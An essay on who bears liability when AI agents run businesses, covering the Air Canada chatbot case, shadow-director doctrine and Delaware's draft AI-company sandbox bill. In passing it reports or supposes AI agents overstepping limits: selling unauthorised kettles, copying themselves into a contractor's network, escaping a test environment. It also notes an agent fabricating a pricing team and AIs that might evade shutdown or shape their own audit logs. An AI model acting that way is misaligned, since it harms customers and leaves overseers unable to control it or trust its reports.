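Suppose that while the owner sleeps, the coffee shop's AI decides to start selling electric kettles. It finds a cheap overseas supplier, doesn't ask for a safety certificate, and sells 60 kettles by morning. One has a faulty switch, boils dry and starts a fire that costs a customer $80,000. The LLC has $6,000 in the bank and no insurance, and the supplier has stopped answering emails. The customer can't sue the AI, so unless someone else pays, the customer bears the loss.

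### The company's own liability

The customer's easiest claim is against the LLC. In the United States, anyone harmed by a product can claim against any link in its supply chain, as Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. Liability is usually strict, which means that it doesn't depend on how careful the seller was. The LLC sold the kettle, so it makes no difference who or what chose it. (Some states excuse a retailer that only passed on a sealed product, though often not when the manufacturer is out of reach.)

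Claims that depend on fault are harder. Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for a wrong that an employee commits at work, but software can't legally commit a wrong. Gabison and Xian think vicarious liability might still suit highly autonomous agents. If it doesn't apply, the customer has to show that the company itself was at fault, for example by choosing an AI that couldn't check certificates (negligent selection) or failing to monitor it (negligent supervision).

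The LLC might reply that the AI chose the kettle and the company didn't. Air Canada made a similar argument to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong advice about bereavement discounts. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The airline argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal paraphrased this as the much-quoted idea that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, so Air Canada was as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for any other page.

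Air Canada therefore lost because of its own carelessness. It had a duty to Moffatt to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, it failed to do so, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. By the same reasoning, the coffee-shop LLC would be liable if its AI had carelessly described the kettle as "safety tested".

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Two of its sums are out by C$10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, so the damages should have been C$670.88.)

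The ruling is a weak precedent. Courts don't have to follow it, and it settled a small claim on written submissions, with no lawyer for Moffatt and an employee representing the airline. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't file the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might do better. Hedley (2024), writing to a mailing list of private-law scholars, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The case also concerned a wrong answer about the company's own policy, not an AI that chose what to sell.

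Firmer support has since come from California, where *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the LLC could argue, for example, that the customer had tampered with the switch.

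The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in its *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement starts from the premise that an AI has no legal personality and can't be liable, so liability has to fall on others. Another firm, Stevens & Bolton, notes that the statement isn't binding, but it would be a useful guide for a judge with few earlier cases to follow.

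### When the owner has to pay

The customer can collect at most $6,000 from a judgment against the LLC. Limited liability means the customer can't collect the other $74,000 from the owner merely because she owns or manages the company. She would have this protection even if she had chosen the kettle herself, provided she took reasonable care.

She has no such protection for her own wrongdoing. The customer could sue her personally if she had read an email about an earlier kettle fire and left the listing up to clear the stock, or if she had told the AI to skip safety certificates because they slowed down its orders.

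It is harder to hold the owner personally liable for careless set-up, because the duties to select and supervise an agent carefully fall on the principal, here the LLC. The customer would have to show that the owner's own carelessness endangered customers. Switching off a filter that blocked uncertified electrical goods would be good evidence of this, especially if the settings record the date and her login. Not looking at the app for a month is weaker evidence, because courts are generally less willing to hold managers personally liable for failing to act.

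A court can also disregard the separation between company and owner, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The test varies by state, but a court usually wants evidence that the two weren't separate in practice, and that treating them as separate would lead to fraud or serious injustice. Typical evidence includes household bills paid from the company's account, missing financial records, and far too little money for the risks the company takes. An AI could create some of this evidence on its own, such as by moving money between the owner's account and the company's to cover an invoice. Whether a court would hold that against an owner who didn't know about it is untested.

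Veil piercing is hard to apply to an absentee owner because courts developed it mainly for owners who dominate their companies, and an owner who leaves everything to software does not appear to do so. Courts also rarely pierce the veil only because a company has too little money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the defendant had allegedly divided a taxi fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court refused to let an injured pedestrian reach the defendant's personal assets on that basis alone. The ruling would help an owner who gives each of her AI agents its own LLC, as Crawford recommends.

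### The companies that supplied the AI

The customer could also sue the AI's suppliers, who may be the developer that trained the underlying model and a start-up that built a shop-running agent on top of it. If a court treats the agent as a service, the customer has to prove that the supplier didn't take reasonable care, but if it treats the agent as a product, the customer may be able to claim for a defective design without that proof. Gabison and Xian point out that software has features of both. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product.

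A supplier can often prevent accidents more cheaply than an owner can. The owner can't inspect or repair the model, while the start-up could add one certificate check that covers every shop it serves. Suppliers object that they can't predict how people will use their agents and so can't estimate the risk. Gabison and Xian propose letting suppliers and users divide the risk by contract, once courts or legislators have settled who is liable when there is no contract. But such a contract wouldn't bind the customer whose kitchen burned. It might also leave the owner with most of the risk. Desai and Riedl expect AI suppliers' terms to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms do now.

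The model developer is probably harder to hold liable. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the UK taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. But a start-up that advertises an AI buyer for shops would struggle to argue that an unsafe product was unforeseeable.

### Doctrines for finding a hidden director

Company law already has ways to hold liable a person who runs a company without appearing in its records, such as a bankrupt who acts through a relative. Section 250 of the UK Companies Act defines a director as "any person occupying the position of director, by whatever name called". Company Record's *Shadow Directors and the People the Register Doesn't Name* describes this definition as functional. Someone who does a director's job without a valid appointment is a de facto director.

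Section 251 of the *Companies Act 2006* defines a shadow director as a person on whose "directions or instructions" the company's directors are "accustomed to act". HMRC's *National Minimum Wage Manual* notes that this person may be an individual or a company.

Suppose the coffee shop were a British company with the owner as its only director, and the AI needed her approval for each purchase. The section 251 test would then work as follows:

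1. Somebody must direct or instruct the director. The AI only makes proposals, but in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2001) the Court of Appeal held that advice can be enough.
2. The director must be accustomed to comply. An owner who approved 600 payments without changing one, as in the phone-case shop, would meet this condition.
3. Whoever gives the instructions must be a person. Software isn't one, so the AI cannot be a shadow director.

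If the AI had bought the kettles without asking, no director would have acted on an instruction. The AI would look more like a de facto director, because it would have done a director's work itself, but section 250 also applies only to a person.

An investigator can still look for someone who uses the AI to steer the company. The answers below are only likely outcomes, because they apply the statute to cases that no court seems to have decided.

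| Who is behind the AI | What they do | Shadow director? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's brother | Rewrites the AI's instructions every week and takes the profits | Very likely, because the AI only passes on his instructions |
| The start-up that operates the agent | Makes it favour suppliers that pay the start-up a commission | Arguable, if the owner habitually approves those suppliers |
| A consultant | Gives professional advice on the settings | No, if he does nothing more |
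| The model's developer | Trains a general-purpose model and has never heard of the shop | Very unlikely |
| The owner | Writes the instructions herself | No need to ask, because she is already a director |

The shadow director doctrine can therefore apply to an operator who steers the company, but rarely to the model's developer. If no human is steering the AI, the doctrine adds no one who could be held liable. It would also give the injured customer little direct help. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company, so the customer would benefit only if the company became insolvent and its liquidator recovered money from the shadow director.

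### Should the law treat software like a human agent?

Some American scholars hope that agency law, the law on people who act for others, can help instead. Desai and Riedl, who prefer technical limits to legal penalties for software, use agency law only as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They disagree with the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who wants society to take the word "agent" in its full legal and social sense and warns of an AI that orders a thousand pizzas. Desai and Riedl reply that an AI can't buy anything without the seller's cooperation, and that online shops and card companies can already check orders. Their reply is convincing for an AI that buys pizza, but less so for the kettles, because there the AI was running the shop that should have done the checking.

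Desai and Riedl also object to Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's proposal that the law ascribe intentions to AI programs, including an intention to cause the foreseeable results of what they do. They think this language suggests human abilities that software lacks and could encourage calls for legal personhood, with its liability shields. The two positions differ less in practice than this objection suggests, because Ayres and Balkin also want to settle which people are responsible for using the AI.

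Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law useful for diagnosing problems but doubts its usual remedies, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on software that makes decisions very quickly and in ways people can't interpret. Desai and Riedl agree that the remedies don't transfer directly, but they say he neglects third parties and the controls engineers already have.

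Third parties lose a possible defendant when software replaces a human agent. If a human agent makes a contract without revealing whom he works for, the other side can hold both him and his principal to it. A supplier who believed Luna's claim to own the San Francisco gift shop could not hold Luna to a contract as well as the real owner, because Luna is software.

Agency law also normally assumes that an agent works for the person who appointed it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine an AI that finds an item at $425 but buys it for $450 because the company that supplies the AI has a deal with the more expensive seller. Lee (2025) calls developers with this kind of persistent, partly hidden influence "shadow principals", argues that present law lacks adequate tools to deal with them, and would adapt agency law to do so. The term resembles "shadow director" but creates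 no liability by itself. *AI Agents are not ready* is more sceptical about fitting AI into agency law, because trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an AI does, which leaves no single person for it to be loyal to.

*Acting with AI* (2026) relies on established factors from the law of civil wrongs: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability, and departure from the assigned task. This avoids the dispute over whether software is an agent. In the kettle case, an owner who told the AI to sell "coffee and accessories" could hardly claim that selling kettles was outside its job. An owner who had limited it to beans would have a better argument, and the question would then be why the software ignored the limit.

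Other proposals would change developers' legal duties. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes Maarten Herbosch's suggestion that courts treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, which would give injured people a familiar kind of claim. Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors would place legal duties on AI agents themselves, without necessarily making them legal persons, and have developers design them to refuse illegal acts. An AI built that way might have refused to sell an illegal kettle, but its legal duty doesn't help the customer after the fire, because the AI has no money.

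### Blaming the owner or excusing her

Making the owner pay can be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Such a person works like a car's crumple zone, but protects the technology instead of the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly with unreliable speed readings.

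A hired nominal owner fits this description well. Suppose a woman lends her name to the kettle business for $200 a month and has no password to the software. If she has to pay for the fire, the people who chose the AI and take the profits lose nothing, so they have little reason to make it safer. The coffee-shop owner is different because she chose the AI, can restrict it and keeps its earnings. But she could still have to pay for a flaw that only the developer could have found.

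Excusing owners who didn't decide would reward them for not checking on their businesses. An owner who reads about a kettle fire and hesitates may be personally liable, but she would have a better defence if she had never opened her messages. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is hard to prove that she left a message unread on purpose.

Limited liability makes this worse. Suppose a safety check costs $300 per product and would prevent every accident, and that one unchecked product in 200 causes an $80,000 loss. Each check prevents $400 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But the LLC has only $6,000 to lose, so its expected loss is $30 per product, and the owner saves money by skipping the check.

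Both objections are much weaker if liability is based on profit and the choice to deploy the AI, rather than on each decision. The law already does this elsewhere. A shop may have to pay for a defect it couldn't have detected, and an employer for a delivery driver's carelessness that it didn't witness. A common justification is that they chose to run the activity and profit from it. On this basis, the coffee-shop owner would be responsible for the kettle because she put an AI in charge of buying and kept the proceeds, whether or not she was asleep. The hired nominal owner would owe little, and whoever chose the AI and took the profits would owe most. The AI's suppliers also profit from its use, so they could owe a share that depends on how far they could have prevented the failure.

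At present, this reasoning mostly makes only the company liable, not its owner, and the liability shield in Delaware's draft bill raises the same difficulty. There is a case for protecting owners, since few people would open a small shop if they could lose their home over one bad kettle. Compulsory insurance would be a reasonable compromise. With $100,000 of cover, the customer in this example would get paid and the owner would keep her house. The insurer would also have a reason to charge her less if her AI refused to buy anything without a safety certificate.

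## Company forms that need no human manager

Existing law lets an owner leave every decision to software without telling anyone. Two other designs would write the software's role into the company's rules. Law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that LLC statutes already let a human set up a company for a program to run and then leave the company. Delaware's draft bill would instead keep an owner, name an AI as manager, and protect the owner from liability for most of what the AI does.

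### Bayern's company without members

Bayern set out his idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and developed it in later work. It takes four steps:

1. A human forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program to the LLC, along with any money it needs.
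4. She withdraws as a member. The LLC now has no members, but its operating agreement stays in force.

If the coffee-shop owner did this, her AI still wouldn't be a legal person, but it would control one, the LLC. The LLC could own the beans and sign supply contracts, and the agreement would require it to follow the program each time.

Whether the fourth step works depends on the state. Many states base their LLC law on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that the owner can waive this rule in the operating agreement before she leaves, because it isn't on the statute's list of rules that an agreement can't change. Delaware's LLC statute is stricter, and a company without members dissolves unless someone arranges for a new member, normally within 90 days. Bayern has also described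 a way around such rules, in which two LLCs become each other's only member before the humans withdraw from both.

Courts may not accept this arrangement. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who criticised the idea in 2018, thought it stretched LLC law well beyond what its drafters intended. A judge might also doubt that an agreement still exists once its only human party has left. No court appears to have ruled on such a company. Even if a court accepted one, the bank's and the IRS's records would still name a woman who had left.

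A founder's formal withdrawal also proves little about who decides. If she kept the server password, she could still change the program and, through it, everything the company does. Unlike a nominal owner, she would have real authority but not appear in the records. An investigator who finds an LLC without members should look for whoever can alter the software.

### From LoPucki's warning to the essay in *Science*

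Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's reading and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki predicted that companies with no human controller would do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A program can't be sent to prison for laundering money, for example. Owning a company would also give the program an identity, so it could trade without anyone noticing it was a program.

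LoPucki doubted that any one government could prevent algorithms from controlling companies. Algorithms could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. Companies can also move their registration easily, and states compete for the fees, so a state that banned algorithmic control would mostly drive companies to register elsewhere.

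The point about ignorance has held up well, now that American companies no longer file federal ownership reports. The prediction about crime has much less support. A founder who really withdraws gives up the profits, so a criminal who wants to stay hidden would do better to hire a nominee and keep the money. People with an ideological aim, or people who withdraw only on paper, are more likely to use these company forms.

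In 2023, Daniel Gervais and John Nay published the essay *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* in the journal *Science*. The essay found nothing in several states' laws that clearly bars an AI from operating a company alone, according to *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). Gervais and Nay thought that giving AI a legal form would be better than trying to ban it, because people would then have something to sue.

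Nay now has a commercial interest in the question. He runs Norm Ai, which encodes law into AI systems and leads the partnership developing Delaware's framework with industry. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, who wrote the 2026 article with him, is Delaware's Secretary of State.

### What Delaware's draft would create

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Its manager would be software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". So even under the bill's wording, someone other than the software sets the goals.

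AICs could exist only within a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials may exempt approved companies from particular state rules. The trial would last 30 months, and each company would have at most 24 months to finish its test. A committee with ten voting members would choose the participants. The governor would appoint four members, and the Secretary of State would chair the committee and appoint two more, so the two officials would control seven of the ten seats. Rejected applicants could not appeal.

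The coffee-shop owner could not enter the trial with her present business. The June text requires a single *member*, which during the trial must be a Delaware company or similar entity, although Cawley describes the plan as needing only a single human. She would therefore have to put a company between herself and the AIC. The AIC could also do business only with other entities, so it would have to sell its coffee to offices instead of individuals. A shop that sells to passers-by would not qualify, even though *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) introduces the proposal through Luna's gift shop in San Francisco.

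The public certificate of formation would have to name the member, describe the company's purpose and state that an AI agent manages its affairs and conducts its business. The company's name would include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for. This is an improvement on an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate.

The certificate might still not lead an outsider to a human. The member it names would be a company, and if that company were an ordinary LLC, its own certificate might name nobody. The AIC must give its registered agent the name of an individual who represents the member, and the application must name a human contact. But the representative's name stays in the agent's files, and the state would keep the contact's name confidential.

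The draft forbids an AIC from being the member of another AIC. It doesn't clearly forbid an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that is the member of a second AIC, so someone might recreate Bayern's circle with four companies. This is unlikely, because the committee would have to approve both AICs and each member would still need a human representative, but the loophole should be closed.

### Which powers the AI would hold

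The AI would run the business, but the member would hold most of the powers that determine whether there is a business to run.

| Power | Who would hold it | Section of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Manage daily business and make contracts | AI manager | 81-301 |
| Choose, alter or replace the AI | Member | 81-102, 81-205, 81-301 |
| Change the company's stated purpose | Member | 81-202 |
| Pay profits to the member | AI manager or member | 81-406 |
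| Sue to enforce the company's rights | Member only | 81-702 |
| Sell the company | Member | 81-502 |
| Close the company | Member at will; a court or the trial's administrator for cause | 81-601, 8009 |

The rule on lawsuits doesn't match what supporters have said. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer and principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might file and defend lawsuits. But section 81-702 lets only the member bring an action in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. If a supplier took the AIC's money and delivered nothing, the AI could not sue unless the member agreed. The drafters may have meant only to stop outsiders from suing on the company's behalf, in which case they should reword the section.

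An AIC without a member dissolves, and its operating agreement can't change this. This closes the gap Bayern relied on. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that had gone 30 days without an AI agent. Other grounds include too little capital, activities outside the stated purpose and unlawful conduct. The trial's administrator (the Secretary of State or someone she chooses) could order a company dissolved immediately on reasonable suspicion of similar faults.

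Applicants must swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate the AI when their test ends or when officials order it. They must also describe their emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity. The draft doesn't require a timed test of the shutdown, and swearing to the ability doesn't show that anyone is watching the AI. The draft is stronger on what happens afterwards, because each applicant must plan for its unfinished obligations and either carry them out or find someone who will.

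The draft act has no transitional rule for claims against companies that close near the end of the trial. A dissolved AIC can publish a notice that gives some claimants three years to sue, but the act expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it. These companies could therefore face claims after the law that created them had lapsed.

### How much the owner may intervene

The Delaware General Assembly draft doesn't limit how much the owner, called the member, can intervene. The operating agreement can't take management away from the AI, but the AI must follow the agreement, so the member can fill it with rules such as a maximum price per kilo. The member may also change the AI's "structure, abilities, and training" without amending the agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of them stays correct, so a member who rewrote the prompt every week would probably comply.

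The word "routine" comes closest to limiting how much the member can supervise the software. If the member supervises it routinely, a creditor could argue that it no longer fits the definition of an AI agent and that the company therefore has no manager. Going 30 days without a manager would be a ground for dissolution. A court might answer that the definition describes what the software can do, regardless of how closely someone watches it.

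The word "routine" would also make the definition classify companies badly. Suppose the phone-case and bicycle-parts shops sold only to other businesses. The phone-case owner intervened routinely, although the AI made the choices. The bicycle-parts owner intervened far less often but changed many of the decisions that mattered most. The definition might therefore exclude the phone-case shop, which an AI directs, and include the bicycle-parts shop, which a human directs.

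A human could openly manage an AIC for short periods. If the company loses its AI, the member has to run it until appointing another, which must happen within 30 days. A member could stay within this limit by repeatedly dismissing the AI, running the company for 29 days and installing a new AI for a day. Officials would presumably expel such a company from the trial if they noticed.

### A shield that doesn't depend on being passive

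The draft makes it easier to hold the AIC itself responsible. Section 81-103 presumes that the AI and the company know any fact the AI holds or can derive from its training. It also presumes that the AI intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. Suppose an AIC sells the faulty kettle to an office, and the fire injures someone in the flat upstairs. If the model's training had covered the manufacturer's recall notices, the company would struggle to argue that nobody there knew about the danger. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls it uncertain how these presumptions would work in practice. The draft doesn't say what evidence would rebut the presumptions, and they don't apply to the member.

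Under section 81-303, as in any LLC, the member doesn't owe the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. While the AIC has adequate capital, the section also prevents anyone from holding the member liable solely because the company was its "instrumentality", or under agency law. A claimant would normally use these arguments against an owner who had secretly run everything, and the first is central to ordinary veil piercing.

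An owner who secretly makes the company's decisions could therefore keep this part of the liability shield without pretending to be passive, as long as she kept the company funded.

| The member's conduct | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Secretly makes every decision and keeps the AIC funded | Keeps the shield against claims that rest only on its control |
| Does the same while the AIC is short of capital | A claimant may argue that the AIC was its instrument, but has to prove it |
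| Tells a buyer that a kettle is safe, knowing that it isn't | Liable for its own conduct |
| Fails to notice the AI selling goods outside the stated purpose | Liable if it should have known |
| Signs a certificate stating that an AI manages the company, knowing this to be false | Liable to anyone who lost money by relying on it |

A member would still benefit from posing as passive where a claim depends on the member's own conduct. If every record attributes the decisions about the kettle to the AI, the injured neighbour has no evidence against anyone but the AIC. Posing as passive would also help against the exception for willful violations of law. That exception is broad, because the draft counts a violation as willful if the person committing it *should* have known that the law prohibited such conduct. But it applies only if the member "used" the AIC to commit the violation, and a member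 who claims that the AI acted alone will deny having done so. The false certificate wouldn't help the neighbour either, since he never read it.

The exception for sales outside the stated purpose gives owners some reason to monitor what the company sells. If the AIC's purpose were to sell coffee beans, a member that should have noticed it selling kettles would be liable for allowing those sales. An owner could weaken the exception by stating a purpose as broad as "coffee and kitchen goods", though the draft requires a reasonably detailed description and the committee would see it in advance.

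### How much money stands behind the company

An AIC has adequate capital if it meets five conditions. It must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does, and pay its debts on time. It must also hold a minimum amount in cash, which the Secretary of State would set later, and its assets must exceed its liabilities plus that minimum.

Suppose the minimum is $40,000, and the AIC had $50,000 in cash and no debts when its AI listed the kettle. The company met the test at that moment, so the neighbour can't argue that it was the member's instrument. The fire then left it owing $80,000.

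Other clauses may make the member pay anyway. Section 81-402 requires the member to add money whenever the AIC needs more to stay adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. After the fire, the AIC would need assets of more than $120,000, so the member would owe the AIC more than $70,000, enough for the neighbour to collect in full. A court might reject this reading because it leaves so little limited liability, and a member might try to avoid the duty by dissolving the AIC quickly. Ann Lipton, on the Business Law Prof Blog, doubts that an AIC would give its owners the intended protection, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Alternative Entities*. Jenkins doesn't give her reasons, but these two clauses are grounds for the same doubt.

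The choice between the readings affects safety. In the earlier example, a $300 safety check guards against a one-in-200 risk. If the member can lose only the AIC's $50,000, the check saves the member $250 on average, so it isn't worth buying. It is worth buying if the member has to cover the whole loss.

Either way, there is another company between the human owner and the business. During the trial the member is an entity, usually with its own limited liability. The draft requires proof that this parent has adequate capital when it applies, but if the parent later ran out of money, the neighbour would go unpaid.

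The member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, which should encourage it to pay attention. But only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so it would have to sue itself for neglect. A court-appointed receiver might be able to bring that claim while winding up the company, but the harm would already be done.

### Records that the AI writes

The draft would require something close to a log of the owner's interventions. The AI must keep a signed record of any action it takes, and section 81-404 requires the member to do the same. No American company currently has to keep such a log, so this may be the most useful part of the proposal for anyone trying to find out who decides.

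The required log leaves out too much, though. It need not include the AI's original proposal, the reasons for an action or the time the owner spent on it. If the AI proposes one supplier, the member tells it to use another and the AI places the order, the log may show the order only as the AI's act. The member should record the instruction, but "action" is undefined, and a member could change the result by asking "Are you sure about this one?" without appearing to have taken an action.

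The part of the draft about the trial would help because it defines "record" more broadly, to include everything the AI receives as input or creates as output. Participants must keep their business records of the test for at least two years after they leave the trial, and the administrator may inspect them. A typed instruction is an input, so an auditor could compare the owner's messages with the AI's signed records and find the supplier she chose. The auditor would probably miss a phone call in which she asked the developer to retrain the model to prefer that supplier.

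The AI's account may be false, as when an agent at Andon Labs made up a pricing team. The owner can also alter the AI, so its records aren't independent of hers. Fasken asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence used to judge it. In background material quoted in WHYY's Delaware news report *'Not putting brakes on'*, Norm Ai's executives concede that agents' behaviour "may not be fully predictable" in all situations.

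Some descriptions of the plan include stronger safeguards that are not in the June text. Fasken describes limits coded into the AI, which the AI must check before acting. State representative Krista Griffith told reporters that an attorney would review the logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. These safeguards may come from a later version or from rules that officials expect to write.

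The committee could fix much of this by rule. It could require each input and output to be sent immediately to an outside store that neither the owner nor the AI can edit, and have auditors compare samples with bank statements. It could also clarify the penalty for missing records. A breach can now get a company removed from the trial, but an AIC's failure to observe management formalities isn't by itself a reason to hold its member liable.

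The public would see very little of this material. Records that participants submit to the state would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, which Quinn calls "a big transparency question". The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports would be optional. A journalist who read that an AI manages the company could have no way to check whether it does.

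### Giving liability a stable target

Even an accurate log may not show which AI acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person in 2030 who lets an AI speed up a slow home internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can tell how many AIs were involved or which was at fault.

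Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. The "thin" kind ties every AI action to a human principal. The "thick" kind picks out the AI itself as a lasting unit with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever misbehaved. They propose to achieve both with an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and any act in the company's name without it would have no legal effect. The owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could grant narrower permissions to others.

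The thin kind follows from the rule that identifiable humans must own every A-corp, while the thick kind would have to develop over time. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp would hold both. A managing AI would therefore have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and to avoid conduct that leads to damages. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. On this argument, the remaining companies would respond to fines much as a rational person does.

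No experiment has tested this theory, and Claudius's record weighs against it, since the threat of bankruptcy didn't stop it from giving discounts. Newer models may manage their budgets better. The theory also depends on the AI losing something when it pays damages. An owner who quietly covers the losses, as Andon Labs almost certainly does for Luna, removes the penalty, and the top-up duty in Delaware's draft might do the same.

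Delaware's AIC resembles an A-corp but lacks two important features. During the trial, its member would be a company rather than an identifiable human, and its signed records wouldn't need a unique certificate. It would also be voluntary, and Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption won't be enough.

A certificate would greatly help someone with a claim by showing which company acted, but it wouldn't show who made the choice. An owner who kept a copy of the certificate could place an order herself, and the record would look the same as if the AI had placed it.

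### The arguments over Delaware's plan

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say they want to create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They expect bans to fail. Without a careful American framework, they argue, AI businesses will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. They think it is better to "pilot agentic commerce in daylight". Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this", given how many companies register there.

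But a customer can already sue the coffee shop's LLC. The AIC would add compulsory capital, disclosure and records. The offshore argument is also weaker than it looks, because the trial is voluntary. Someone who wants to run an anonymous AI business is unlikely to apply to a committee that asks about criminal convictions and requires proof of funds. The trial could still produce useful evidence about honest companies.

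Critics focus on the liability shield. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the idea "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worries about "outsourcing liability". Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia sees "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm that AI-governed companies could cause. According to Cawley, Andrew Baker told the Financial Times that the shield is too generous. State representative Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that the shield would "encourage riskier models to be used".

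Officials and the drafter describe the shield differently. Patibanda-Sanchez has said "We're not trying to shield liability", and that the aim is to define where liability lands. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join would be the chance to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. Zeberkiewicz's account fits the draft's text better. Asked whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", but added that he didn't think a company would do that. The draft excludes only banking by name, though the committee could refuse a dangerous application.

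The critics have the better case on the liability shield, but their case against running any trial is weaker. The state could keep the record-keeping, capital and disclosure requirements and drop the clause that sets aside instrumentality and agency arguments. Companies that wanted only to test an AI manager would lose little. Fasken reports suggestions of compulsory insurance or a guarantee from the parent company. Either would help people the company injures more than a presumption about what the AI knew.

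July's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, made some legislators more cautious. Patrick Callahan, who chairs Delaware's sandbox subcommittee, replied that those failures involved technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, while the state's sandbox is a set of legal rules. "The difference is like a firewall and a fire code," he told WHYY. The distinction is sound, but the legal rules still depend on someone being able to shut the AI down, and an AI that escaped its test environment might also escape the off switch its owner swore to.

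Part of Delaware's motive is money. The more than two million companies with their legal home in the state pay over $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". At the draft's annual tax of $1,000, even a thousand AICs would bring in only $1 million, so the benefit depends on making the form permanent after the trial. This is the competition for registrations that LoPucki warned about, although Delaware is using it to bring AI-run companies into the open.

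### Congress asks for the documents

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer about the plan. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* quotes his concern that the plan could "protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility". He also warned of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use state rules to lock out competitors. His committee wants documents and communications going back to 1 January 2025, including officials' "internal AI chat logs".

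Comer's complaint about secrecy has some basis. Patibanda-Sanchez had declined to answer WHYY's questions about the state's relationship with Norm Ai. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the scheme announced it with the founder of the firm building it. Delaware Public Media found that the state paid the firm, under its legal name, Nomos AI, $10,000 for consulting in September. The fee is small, and Nay doesn't sit on the subcommittee that produced the draft. Norm Ai would gain more from a leading position in a new market than from the fee.

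Meyer noted that the letter arrived just before an election and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. Comer had asked for a reply by 9 November, but none appears to have become public.

Griffith said in late October that the state's AI Commission still had questions about the draft bill and had not yet sent it to the governor or lawmakers. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it. Legislators return in January 2027 and will probably take it up that year. Because the draft imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members elected to each house.
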